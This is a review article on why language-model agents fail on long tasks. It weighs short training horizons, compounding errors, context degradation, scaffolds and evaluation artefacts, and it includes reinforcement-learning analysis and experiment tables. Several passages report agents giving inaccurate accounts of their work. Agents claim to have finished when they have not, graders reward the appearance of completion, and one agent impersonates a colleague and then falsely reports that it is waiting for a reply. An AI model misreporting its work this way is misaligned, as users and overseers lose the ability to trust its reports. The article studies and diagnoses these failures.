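# Why AI agents fail on long tasks: training horizon against capability, context, scaffold and evaluation limits

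## The failures and the five explanations offered for them

An AI agent is a language model that acts in a loop. A person gives it a task, and the model writes an action, such as a command to run, a file to edit or a web page to open. A program carries out the action and returns the result as text. The model reads the result and writes the next action, and this repeats until the model stops or something stops it. Agents now handle many short jobs well, such as fixing a single bug. On jobs that need hundreds of actions, they often quit early, present partial work as complete, or run out of time. Researchers and developers have offered five main explanations, which call for quite different fixes.

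### How an agent runs and how it learns

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) divides each turn of the loop into steps. The agent observes its surroundings, chooses an action based on its plan and memory, carries out the action, and updates its record of the current state. An error can enter at any of these steps, and the next turn builds on it.

The model only turns text into text. The scaffold, the software around the model, handles the rest: prompts, tools, memory files, and rules for retrying and stopping. Many developers call it a harness. The scaffold also determines what the model reads at each turn, up to the limit of the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take in at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). A simple scaffold gives the model the whole run so far, including every command and every line of output, so a long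 job fills the window and the scaffold has to cut some of the text. It can replace the earlier parts with a summary and let the same agent continue, which developers call compaction. Or it can start a fresh agent with an empty window and a written handover, which is called a context reset.

Developers train agents in two main ways. In imitation learning, the model learns to reproduce the actions in example runs, called trajectories, which often come from a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, and each complete attempt is called an episode. A grader scores the episode when it ends, and the training algorithm makes the actions in high-scoring episodes more likely. Often the whole episode gets a single score. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) points out that the algorithm can then reinforce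 whatever the model did on the way to a high score, sound or not, because nothing checks those actions separately.

The training horizon is the length of these episodes or example trajectories, measured in steps, tokens or time. The deployment horizon is the length of the task the agent is given later, in use or in a test. The effective horizon is how far ahead a reward can be and still influence what the agent learns to do now, which is not quite the same as either.

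### What goes wrong on a long task

Suppose a developer gives an agent a list of 40 features for a web application. The agent builds 12, ends the run and reports that the application is finished. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long running agents* describes a similar failure, in which agents joined a project partway through, saw that earlier agents had made progress, and declared the job done.

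The agent in this example failed in two ways. It chose to end the run with 28 features still to build, which is premature completion, and it reported the task as done when it was not, which is a false completion claim. Complaints about agents tend to combine the two. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, describes AIs that "stop working early and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't". But an agent that stopped after 12 features and reported "12 of 40" would have made no false claim. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes an unfinished task from an inaccurate report of it.

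Smyth and colleagues measured separately how often agents stopped short and how often they misreported it. They asked twelve models to review every file in a folder and checked the record of each run to see which files the agent had seen. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent never saw a distinctive line from at least one file. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews the agent explicitly claimed to have covered everything, in 27.5% it did not mention the gap, and in 19.6% it admitted the gap. The share of admissions ranged from about 4% for GPT-5.6-luna to 41% for Claude Opus 5, so stopping short and misreporting it are separable in practice. The team designed the scenarios to strain a thorough reviewer, so these rates should not be applied to agents in general. Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.24% of a sample of 435 reports from real coding sessions, but they counted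 all kinds of false claims, including wrong technical explanations.

A timeout, in which a limit on time, steps or tokens ends the run while the agent is still working, can leave the same 12 features behind, perhaps with the thirteenth in progress. A pass-or-fail score doesn't distinguish a timeout from premature completion, but the record of the run shows which one happened. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, sorted 660 unsuccessful runs on a set of 46 long command-line tasks. The 90-minute limit ended 79% of them, and the agent's own decision to stop ended 19%.

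In other failures, the agent keeps working without making progress. An agent that drifts from the goal loses track of what the developer asked for; it might spend hours restyling the login page while 28 features remain to be built. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes another case, from a simulated company, in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and for the remaining 81 turns reported that it was waiting for a reply. An agent can also repeat an action that has already failed. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) cites a study in which coding agents, as their conversations grew, re-read files they had already processed and retried tool calls that had not worked. In over-persistence, the reverse of stopping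 early, the agent keeps going after it has finished the task or after further work has stopped helping.

None of these names identifies a cause. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compiles 36 types of breakdown from 55 studies and lists "Stopping Too Early" as one that can arise while an agent plans or while it carries out the plan.

### Long tasks, long contexts and long-term memory

Much of the confusion about what causes these failures comes from the word "long". *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, separates three properties that the literature tends to treat as one. A long task requires many decisions or actions in sequence, no matter who attempts it. A long context means that the model can attend to many tokens at once. Long-term memory means that the whole system keeps information from one step or session available at a later one.

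Long tasks, long contexts and long-term memory can each occur without the others. The 40-feature job is a long task for any agent, but a scaffold that resets the context after every feature keeps the context short. The agent that starts the thirteenth feature then depends on memory for information about the remaining 27, and that memory may be just a file listing the features. A model that reads a very long document to answer one question has a long context but a short task. A chatbot that remembers a user's preferences can have long-term memory without ever doing a long task.

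The length of a task is also different from the length of a run. Wang, Bai and colleagues define a task's intrinsic horizon as the smallest number of effective actions that an ideal agent would need. Finding and buying wireless headphones under $200 on a website takes eight, and the task is still short if an agent spends fifty actions on it because it keeps failing at one step. Wang, Wen and colleagues make the same point with a task of twenty operations that takes eighty because of repeated failures. A correlation between long runs and failed runs is therefore weak evidence on its own that task length causes failure, because failures also make runs longer.

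The files in the tests by Smyth and colleagues fit inside every model's context window, so running out of room cannot explain why agents left some unread. Performance may still have declined as the window filled, well before it reached its limit.

### The five explanations

The first explanation is a short training horizon. A model learns when to stop from the episodes it trained on. If every episode ended within thirty steps, the model was always rewarded for wrapping up before then, and nothing it might have done at step 300 was ever scored. Faced with 40 features, such a model builds some of them and then writes a closing message, because that worked in training. Dang, Just and Jia (2026) hold a version of this view in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*. They trained the same small model on shorter and longer opening stretches of the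 same example runs, and they report that it stopped too early after training on the shortest stretches and continued too long after training on the longest. They used imitation learning, so the result does not carry over directly to reinforcement learning. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) makes the related claim that short trajectories can teach an agent to operate a terminal but not to complete complex, long tasks on its own. According to *KLong* (2026), remedies without training, such as better context management, help but do not improve the model's own long-task ability. If the short training horizon is to blame, training the same model on longer episodes, with the same grader and scaffold, should remove the early stop.

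A related view is that training causes the failures, but not because its episodes are too short. Smyth and colleagues suggest that graders may reward the appearance of completion, because a confident summary is easy to write and hard to check. They cite OpenAI, which attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts. Longer episodes would not remove this incentive if the grader stayed the same.

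Weak planning or execution could explain the failures even if the agent has no habit of stopping early, because small errors add up over a long task. Suppose each feature takes ten actions, each action succeeds 99% of the time, and the agent never recovers from a mistake. It then gets through 12 features without an error about 30% of the time and through all 40 less than 2% of the time. Real agents do recover from some mistakes, so this calculation overstates the decline, but an agent with a poor plan may also lose track of what remains and mistake a working login page for a finished product. The clearest proponents of this explanation, Wang, Bai and colleagues, conclude from more than 3,100 runs across websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots that failures of planning and memory come to dominate as tasks lengthen. If they are right, the agent should reach feature 40 when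 it is given a sound plan or replaced by a model that makes fewer errors.

The context degradation explanation is that a model makes worse use of the text in its window as the text accumulates, even with room to spare. By the twelfth feature, the window holds many old commands, error messages and pieces of abandoned code, with the original list somewhere near the top, and the model stops taking the remaining features into account. Anthropic reports in an engineering post on long-running applications that models tend to lose coherence as the window fills, and that some hurry to finish when they believe it is nearly full ("context anxiety"). Albayaydh and colleagues treat the accumulation of context as a separate bottleneck from planning and tool use. They cite work on web agents in which success fell from 40–50% to below 10% when the same task was embedded in a longer history, although the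 relevant information was still in the window. The corresponding fix is to give the same model a clean context and a good handover at intervals.

Supporters of the scaffold explanation argue that the model could often build feature 13 if anything prompted it to. A common design ends the run as soon as the model replies without calling a tool, so one careless closing message can end it early. Nothing checks the 40 items, and perhaps no file lists them. Chen and colleagues find that the scaffold often limits the length of task an agent can complete more than the model does. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) reports that a new scaffold raised the score on system-administration tasks in one benchmark from 0.593 to 0.889. Some products already use forced continuation, which tells an agent that has stopped to check its work and go on. In *Practical Loop Engineering*, Osmani describes a command of this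 kind for Anthropic's model, Claude. Whenever the agent tries to stop, a second model tests the user's condition and sends the agent back until it meets the condition or uses up its allotted turns. If the scaffold is at fault, an external checklist and a check on every attempted stop should get the same model to feature 40.

The last explanation is the evaluation artefact, a recorded failure caused by the test rather than the agent. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), 60 of 693 runs reached the pass mark only after the first 30 minutes, so a half-hour limit would have turned all 60 into failures. Wang, Wen and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 runs in one part of a public collection of failed runs, a content filter at the model's provider had killed the coordinating agent, after which the scaffold issued a final answer that no agent had written. Neither work claims that artefacts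 explain most failures on long tasks, and a faulty test cannot explain why a developer opens the application and finds 28 features missing. Where an artefact did cause the failure, a longer time limit, a corrected grader or a clearer task statement should remove it without any change to the agent or scaffold.

### Why the cause matters

Each explanation is a reason to spend money and effort on a different remedy, whether longer training, better models, context management, new scaffolds or better tests. Only the first predicts that more training on long episodes will, by itself, keep agents from stopping early. Such training is expensive. Dang and colleagues trained for about 10 hours at their shortest setting and 51 at their longest, and the agent trained at the longest setting solved fewer tasks than one trained at an intermediate setting.

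Agent failures are easy to misdiagnose from behaviour alone. In April 2026 Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chipmaker AMD, published an audit of nearly 7,000 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Fortune (2026) reports that she concluded the tool had become "lazy", saying that it stopped reasoning early and chose the easiest course over the best one. A model with a habit of finishing quickly would behave the same way. But Anthropic blamed a range of programming issues, including an attempt to make the model more concise, and longer training episodes would have been an expensive way to fix those.

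More than one of the explanations can also be true at once. An agent may plan poorly because it has forgotten a constraint, and a scaffold without a checklist may do no harm until the context fills. Even if longer training helped, the reason would be unclear, because long example runs contain more repairs, checks and changes of strategy than short ones. A model trained on them might reach feature 40 because it no longer stopped early or because it had become better at the work. Distinguishing between these explanations requires ablations, experiments that remove or change one component and keep the rest fixed.

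## What theory predicts about short training and long tasks

The idea that short training produces short-sighted agents predates language-model agents. It comes from reinforcement learning research on simulated robots and toy problems, where training can be "short" because distant rewards count for little or because episodes end early. Language-model training mostly avoids undervaluing distant rewards, but its episodes nearly always end early.

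### Discounting and the effective horizon

An agent in reinforcement learning learns to maximise its return, which is the total reward from the present step onward. In the textbook definition, as given in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), later rewards count for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after it, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ), the usual measure of the effective horizon. At γ = 0.99, the horizon is 100 steps. The weight falls gradually, so a reward 100 steps away still keeps 37% of its weight, but one 500 steps away keeps only about 0.7%. An agent trained this way therefore has almost no reason to act now for a reward 500 steps later.

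Most developers don't train language models with such a discount, so the short-horizon explanation needs further argument. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, finds that nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ = 1, which means no discounting. With a single undiscounted score per episode, as in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a success after 300 turns is worth as much as a success after three. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also uses γ = 1 and points out that an agent with a limited number of turns has a finite return, so the mathematics does not require a discount.

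There is also a good reason to avoid discounting. When the only reward comes at the end, a success at step T returns γ^T and a failure returns zero, so a discount makes the agent trade off success against speed. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) bounds this distortion. A γ of about 0.9997, which is very close to no discount, is enough to keep it below five percentage points in episodes of up to 200 steps.

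Ma and colleagues tested discounting by training three sizes of the same model family on AppWorld, a set of tasks across simulated phone and web applications. Discounting shortened the runs but also led to failures on hard tasks, and the undiscounted version did better at all three sizes. They also attribute the weak results of a rival method, GiGPO, to its default discount factor of 0.95, which gives an effective horizon of 20 turns. With the largest model, GiGPO completed 57% of the tasks on one test set, compared with 75% for GRPO, a standard algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task. *Learning to Explore* (2026) varied the discount factor γ from 0.5 to 1.0 and found that the average number of steps grew with γ in every environment. Near 1.0, however, its agents explored too much and gathered redundant information, so some of the steps that a discount removes are unnecessary.

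### Other ways a short horizon enters training

A few developers deliberately reward speed. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) describes a web-research agent whose reward decays over the steps of a run. In a correct run of T steps with final reward r, step i receives r × γ^(T−i), so earlier steps receive less. Moonshot says the aim is shorter, more efficient exploration. If γ were 0.95, the first action would receive 32% of the final reward in a correct 23-step run, the agent's average number of reasoning steps, and only 8% in a correct 50-step run. The agent could still make long runs despite the decay. Moonshot also trained it with a mechanism that discards unneeded documents from the context, which allowed runs of more than 50 iterations. In an early comparison, a model trained with that mechanism used 30% more iterations than one trained without it.

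Penalties can be more selective than this. The research agent in *Long-MDR* (2026) loses reward for repeating a search even when its final answer is correct, but it is penalized for idling, looping or reaching the cap only when the run is unsuccessful. A general penalty on length is riskier, because runs can grow for reasons other than an agent's wastefulness. In one training campaign described in *T1* (2026), a configuration mismatch caused 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary of earlier work to fail. The agents lost track of what they had done and repeated it, and the average run grew from 22 turns to 30. A length penalty would have pushed those agents to stop sooner without fixing the summaries.

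Caps on episode length are far more common than penalties. NVIDIA's *SWE-RL (Stages 2.1–2.2)*, a published recipe for training a coding agent, allows 200 turns, 3,600 seconds and 196,608 tokens. If each of the 40 features in the earlier example takes ten actions, the whole job takes 400, but an agent trained under this recipe has never gone past turn 200 in training. Caps are usually meant to limit training costs, and *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) gives this reason for limiting the number of actions. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) found that past a certain point, raising the cap brought no measurable gain in reward, while the cost of each training step kept rising in proportion to the cap.

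Whether a cap on episode length teaches an agent to stop early depends on how the trainer scores the episodes it cuts off. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) worked this out for simulated robots in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*. They distinguish tasks with a real deadline from tasks where the time limit exists only for convenience in training. With a real deadline, nothing after it counts, and an agent that can see the remaining time will exploit this. A one-legged hopping robot learned to throw itself forward and fall over just before the limit, because the fall didn't reduce its reward.

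When a time limit exists only in training, Pardo and colleagues call it a common mistake to treat the cut-off as the end of the task. They instead add an estimate of the reward that would have followed the cut-off, a technique called bootstrapping. With this change, the hopper trained in 200-step episodes and learned to hop for at least a million steps. In another task, an agent that pushes a cube to one target after another trained on 50-step episodes and far outperformed the standard method in 1,000-step tests. So training on short episodes does not have to make an agent short-sighted, even when the task is thousands of times longer than those episodes.

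Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They prove that, under some assumptions, an agent trained only on nearby goals can reach arbitrarily distant ones. This requires the agent to choose the same actions whether it is heading for the distant goal or a waypoint on the way. Building feature 13 of a web application may well meet this condition, since the work is much the same as building feature 3. Deciding whether the application is finished seems less likely to meet it, because the right answer after feature 12 depends on how many features are on the list.

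Bootstrapping needs a trained estimate of how promising an unfinished run is. GRPO and similar algorithms do without one, so bootstrapping isn't readily available for most language-model agents. Users of these algorithms have simpler ways to handle a run that reaches the cap. If the agent had to submit an answer and didn't, the obvious score is zero. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), the report on an open coding agent, instead excludes from the update every run that reached the maximum context, the maximum number of steps or a 20-minute timeout. NVIDIA's recipe also turns on a filter for overlong runs. In Ma and colleagues' set-up, the environment grades whatever state the agent has reached when its turns run out.

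Finally, short training can come from the mix of tasks. If most training tasks need 20 turns, the agent practises stopping after about 20 turns, whatever the cap is. Some developers deliberately use such a mix for part of training. For the first fifth of training, *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* excludes inputs above 16,000 tokens and questions that need more than three pieces of evidence, because long cases produced invalid actions and noisy rewards early on. It then adds them back.

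### The decision to stop

Training with an undiscounted reward can still lead an agent to quit early. Suppose the agent has produced something that looks finished. If it stops now, the grader accepts the work with probability 0.5. If it continues to check and repair the work and finishes, the grader accepts it with probability 0.8, but half of these longer runs hit the cap and score zero. Continuing then has an expected reward of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, compared with 0.5 for stopping, so training makes stopping more likely.

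Suppose a training batch contains 100 attempts at the same decision, of which 50 stop and 50 continue. Of the 50 that stop, 25 succeed. Of the 50 that continue, 25 hit the cap and fail, and 20 of the remaining 25 succeed. The average score is 0.45. GRPO reinforces attempts that score above the average and suppresses those below it, so it makes stopping (average score 0.5) more likely and continuing (0.4) less likely.

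If the trainer leaves out the 25 capped runs, the average of the remaining 75 is 0.6. The attempts that continued score 0.8 and those that stopped still score 0.5, so the agent learns to continue, even though the tasks, cap and grader are the same. The other two treatments have the same effect in this example, as long as the estimated value is accurate and the unfinished work is no worse than it was when the agent could have stopped.

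| What happens to a run that hits the cap | Worth of continuing (stopping is worth 0.5) | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| It scores zero | 0.40 | Stop |
| The trainer leaves it out of the update | 0.80 | Continue |
| It receives an accurate estimate of its value (0.8) | 0.80 | Continue |
| The grader scores the work as it stands (0.5) | 0.65 | Continue |

The first row depends heavily on how often the cap cuts runs off. If runs that hit the cap score zero, continuing is still the better choice when fewer than 37.5% of the longer runs hit it. A 200-turn limit on tasks that take 40 turns would rarely matter, and the agent would learn to finish properly. The cap's length alone is therefore poor evidence that a model learned to quit early. The share of training runs that hit the cap and the way the trainer scored them are also needed to judge this.

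A decaying reward like Moonshot's can also make stopping better than continuing, even without a cap. If finishing takes n more steps, continuing is worth 0.8 × γ^n. Stopping is then better when n is at least 47 for γ = 0.99, or at least 10 for γ = 0.95.

Leaving out capped runs could, in extreme cases, teach an agent to persist too long. The agent in the example would learn to continue even if 95% of the longer runs hit the cap, because those runs would be excluded from the update. Under the same cap in deployment, it would mostly run out of time, and an agent that had learned to stop would do better. The runs that finish within the cap are probably also the easier ones, so the 0.8 would overstate the value of continuing.

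Together AI had a different reason for the filter. An agent can stumble on a correct patch without knowing it and then edit random files until the cap ends the run, and rewarding that run would reinforce the aimless editing. During training with the filter, the number of steps per run rose while the text per step shrank. The calculation predicts the rise in steps, but Together AI plotted steps only for training with the filter, so the rise may have had another cause.

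It also matters whether the agent can see the cap. Pardo and colleagues show that an agent without information about the remaining time cannot learn to time its actions to the limit, and has to use one policy that is tolerable on average. This suggests that a language model agent that sees its remaining turns could learn to wrap up only when they are nearly gone, and giving it more turns in deployment would then restore its full effort. An agent that cannot see them would more likely learn to stop whenever the work looks finished, and more turns would not help.

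### Why training episodes stay short

Raising the cap may not be enough, because longer tasks also give this kind of training less to learn from. If each step of a task succeeds 95% of the time and one failed step ruins the run, an agent will complete a 60-step task in 4.6% of attempts. DeepSWE trained on eight attempts per task, and at that rate about 69% of the groups of eight would contain no success. Ma and colleagues explain that a group without a success contributes nothing to the update, because every attempt scores exactly the group's average.

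The problem gets worse quickly as tasks get longer. At 20 steps only 3% of the groups would contain no successes, but at 120 steps 98% would. Using 32 attempts per task rather than eight, as NVIDIA's recipe does, would reduce the 69% to 22% but take about four times the compute. Together AI met the problem in practice with two other collections of coding tasks, where every attempt failed on many of the tasks and the agent improved little. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) reports that rewarding only the final outcome left about 0.2% of attempts usable for training, compared with about 95% under its proposed method.

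This selection shortens the training horizon even when nobody intends it. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of 20-step and 120-step tasks, and the step cap is high enough that no attempt is cut off. If the model succeeds at each step 95% of the time, about 98% of the groups that provide a training signal would come from the 20-step tasks. The developers could truthfully report that they trained on long tasks, even though the model had learned almost everything from short ones.

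Partial credit is one possible solution. Ma and colleagues rerun a task's acceptance checks after every turn during training and reward the agent for each increase in the share of checks passed. An agent that built 12 of 40 features would receive some credit, and building a thirteenth would earn more even if the run later failed. On one test set, their method beat the best method that used only outcome rewards by 4.1 percentage points for the smallest model and by less for the larger ones. It requires checks that measure progress, which many real tasks lack. Dang and colleagues describe training length as a trade-off, in which longer example runs reduce the bias of short supervision but make estimation harder.

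### Failure from compounding errors alone

The assumption that any failed step ruins the run also explains failure on long tasks, without reference to the training horizon. At 99% success per step, the chance of completing a task falls to 50% after 69 steps, and at 99.9% it falls to 50% after 693. An agent trained on episodes of unlimited length would show the same decline if its error rate per step were the same.

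Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this model to data from the research organisation METR on 170 software, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each human-minute of work, so its success rate falls exponentially with task length and each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task would then square the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

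The model predicts that the longest task an agent completes 80% of the time is about a third (0.322) as long as the longest it completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model in the data, METR estimated these lengths at 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered within the margin of error. He took the rough fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that all have to succeed, and that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. But METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), puts the 80% lengths at a quarter to a sixth of the 50% lengths, so the deviations were mostly in the same direction, below the predicted third.

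Hamilton (2026) reanalysed the data with a Weibull curve, whose extra parameter, k, lets the failure rate change during a task. A k of 1 gives Ord's constant rate, and a k below 1 means the rate falls. The fitted k was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models, and about 0.37 for humans. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted this and withdrew the constant rate. Hamilton was more cautious, because the Weibull curve fitted the data about as well as METR's own curve and longer tasks in the data also tend to be harder.

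Zhao (2026) then argued in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves of this kind cannot establish that the failure rate falls. Suppose half of the tasks have a half-life of four hours and the other half have a half-life of 15 minutes. Average success is 45% on one-hour tasks and 36% on two-hour tasks. If the failure rate were constant across all tasks, success would drop to 20% at two hours, so the rate seems to fall even though it is constant within each task. This happens because success on the harder kind is already close to zero at one hour, so the successes that remain are almost all on the easier kind, which has a lower failure rate. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

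Zhao addresses the problem by looking at repeated runs of the same task. If tasks differ a lot in difficulty, runs of the same task will tend to succeed or fail together, and how often they agree shows how much of the curve comes from differences between tasks. METR's repeated runs gave no evidence of a falling failure rate for any model. For the five frontier models in METR's earlier data release, they suggested a rising rate, but only under assumptions that the data cannot verify. In the later release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. A rising rate could mean that errors build on one another, including through self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier mistakes make new ones more likely. It could also mean that the tasks' difficulty grows faster than the time humans need for them. Zhao concludes that distinguishing between these explanations requires experiments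 that run the same task at several lengths.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports an experiment close to this, with 10,664 runs on generated tasks of controlled length. A constant chance of failure per step best described the decline in success in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success followed a threshold or a cliff, and strong models stayed nearly perfect up to a critical length and then failed. Independent errors at a constant rate don't produce a cliff, but a full context window could, as could a task longer than any in the model's training.

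Compounding errors can describe the success rate well without explaining why an agent stops early. In the simple model, an agent that makes a fatal mistake partway through a task continues to the end and fails there. The model produces premature completion only if some mistakes are wrong judgements that the work is done. If each turn carries a 1% chance of such a judgement, half of the agents on a long enough task will have stopped by turn 69, even if they learned no habit from short episodes. However, the two explanations predict different stopping points. Wrong judgements at a constant rate would end some runs at every stage, including the first few turns, while a habit learned from short episodes should end runs near the lengths that were common in training, however long the new task is. Context degradation could produce a similar cluster, so finding one would be evidence against compounding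 errors alone but wouldn't prove that the training horizon was the cause.

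## Experiments that change the length of training

The most direct test of the short-horizon explanation would train copies of one model on episodes of different lengths, give them all the same long tasks, and count how often each one stops before finishing. The imitation-learning experiment by Dang and colleagues comes closest. Other researchers have varied the number of moves in a puzzle, lengthened training in stages, or deliberately ended training episodes early. Their results are harder to reconcile with the idea that short training alone makes agents fail on long tasks.

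### The same example runs, cut at four lengths

Dang and colleagues trained four copies of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on about 59,400 runs in which a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, completed command-line tasks. They trained one copy on the first 4K tokens of each run and the others on the first 8K, 12K and 16K (1K is 1,024 tokens). All four copies then attempted the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench eight times each, using the same simple scaffold.

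| Tokens kept from each run | 4K | 8K | 12K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 78 | 97 | 111 | 110 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 24 | 25 | 29 | 26 |
| Successes with no command error on the way | 17 | 25 | 29 | 27 |
| Successes after at least one command error | 61 | 72 | 82 | 83 |
| Training time (hours) | 10 | 22 | 35 | 51 |

Learning from more of each run helped only up to 12K tokens. The total stayed flat between 12K and 16K because gains on 11 tasks and losses on 13 nearly cancelled out. Two other test sets showed the same plateau. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, for example, successes went from 44 at 4K to 65 at 12K and 64 at 16K.

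Dang and colleagues interpret the results as a shift from stopping too early at 4K to carrying on too long at 16K. Their evidence for early stopping is indirect, because they inferred it from how often agents recovered from errors, how long the runs were, and what happened on particular tasks. They did not count the runs that an agent chose to end with the task unfinished. In their clearest example, a task to repair a web scraper, the 4K model never recovered after seeing the bug. In some runs it dismissed the faulty behaviour as acceptable, which is premature completion. In others it edited a later report instead of the corrupted data file, or spent its remaining budget on an unrelated error, and these look more like failures of diagnosis.

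The table also suggests that longer examples made the model better at the work in general, not just at recovering from errors. Between 4K and 12K, successes without any command error rose by 71%, while successes after an error rose by 34%. If the 4K model's main fault had been giving up after errors, longer examples should mostly have added recoveries.

The 4K model's run lengths don't show a consistent habit of stopping early either. On the web scraper, it averaged 6.9 turns and the 8K model 7.4. On a task that required repairing a broken software build, the averages were 10.5 turns for the 4K model and 15.5 for the 8K model. But on a task involving the text editor Vim, the 4K model averaged 28.3 turns, more than any of the other three copies, while the 8K model averaged only 13.0. A model that had simply learned to stop early would probably not run that long, though this is only one task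 with eight attempts per model.

The evidence for over-persistence is also mixed. Successful runs averaged 12.7 turns at 16K and 10.8 at 12K, but the 16K model also solved some tasks that take a long time. Dang and colleagues interpret its 21 successful runs of at least 20 turns, compared with 11 for the 8K model, as a sign that it can sustain a long recovery. They then interpret the fall in the share of successful runs that finish within 20 turns, from 89% at 8K to 81% at 16K, as a sign of over-persistence. Both interpretations appear to rest on the same runs, since the longer runs make up 11% of the 8K model's successes (11 of 97) and 19% of the 16K model's (21 of 110).

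Comparisons on a single task are more convincing. On a task that requires fixing a software version, the 16K model succeeded in all eight attempts, averaging 17.5 turns. A variant trained on fewer long runs also succeeded every time but averaged 9.9 turns. In failed attempts at the web scraper, the 16K model often had a working script, then broke it while correcting a minor formatting problem or got stuck in repeated corrections. In other runs it made only superficial checks and stopped with defects remaining, so even training on the longest examples did not eliminate premature completion.

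### Why more of each run stopped helping

To explain the plateau, Dang and colleagues prove a bound on how much worse the trained model, or student, imitates the teacher over a whole task than the best imitator of its kind would. If the student learns from the first H decisions of N example runs, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

shortfall ≤ B(H) + K × √[(C(H) + log(2/δ)) / N]

B(H) measures the shortfall from missing the later decisions. Many students could imitate the first H decisions equally well and still behave differently afterwards, and B(H) is the shortfall of the worst one. It falls to zero when H covers the entire run. C(H) is the logarithm of the number of different ways of behaving that the first H decisions can tell apart. It cannot fall as H grows, because later stages add new situations. For example, one run may be repairing a failed installation while another is checking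 its output. K is a constant that depends partly on how much small errors in the early decisions can grow over the whole task.

The paper assumes that B(H) never rises with H, so longer examples can reduce the first term, but they can also increase the second. The best length may therefore be an intermediate one, and it would change with more data. At a fixed H, halving the second term takes four times as many example runs.

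The bound covers only imitation along the teacher's own runs, so it doesn't predict how often a student succeeds when it acts alone and must deal with its own mistakes. Dang and colleagues also state that it does not predict persistence or the length of runs, so it may explain the plateau but not early stopping.

They used the same reasoning to design a better training schedule. The model first learns from all the runs cut at 8K. It then continues to 16K, but only on long runs whose later part the 8K model assigns a high probability, on the theory that these are easier to learn from. Keeping the most likely 75% of the long runs raised successes from 110 to 126. Most of this gain came from training in two stages, because continuing with all the long runs gave 123 successes and a random 75% gave 122. The most likely half also gave 122, and total training time fell from 51 hours to 39. The order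 of training therefore partly explains the 16K model's disappointing result in the first experiment, since the same long runs helped more once the model had learned from the shorter ones.

### Whether the cut itself teaches early stopping

Cutting an example run short removes its ending as well as its later actions. Judging by the number of runs available for the second stage, about two thirds of the examples are longer than 8K tokens. Both models were therefore trained on the endings of short runs only, which made up about a third of the examples for the 8K model and no more than that for the 4K model.

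Cutting long example runs short does not obviously teach a student model to stop early. Suppose 30 of 100 example runs end at turn 5, the other 70 end at turn 25, and the developer cuts every run at turn 10. At turn 5 the student sees 30 runs end and 70 continue, as it would without the cut. The cut removes all evidence about turns 11 to 25, including the 70 late endings, so a student that reaches turn 15 has to guess from what it learned from the first 10 turns. It may stop as soon as a command works, because the endings it saw came after short and probably smooth runs. Or it may carry on without direction, because it never saw a long run end. The 4K model's long runs on the Vim task would fit the second outcome.

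A further control could keep the 4K limit but add the last few turns of the long runs, so that the student also trains on how long tasks end. If the student then no longer stopped early, the cause would be the missing endings rather than the length of the examples. In their controls, Dang and colleagues varied the training schedule and the amount and selection of data, but did not restore the endings while keeping the examples short.

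Because the student only imitates and receives no score, it can't learn that a long run is likely to hit a cap and receive no reward. The findings therefore neither support nor refute the claim that reinforcement learning on short episodes teaches agents to quit. The lengths are also modest, since the longest cut, 16K tokens, is a twelfth of the limit in NVIDIA's reinforcement learning recipe.

### The same rules with more moves

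Long tasks usually differ from short ones in difficulty as well as length. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, separated the two by building tasks that have the same decision rules and reasoning and differ only in how many actions a solution takes. The experiments used Sudoku, web navigation and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles aside to free a blocked car.

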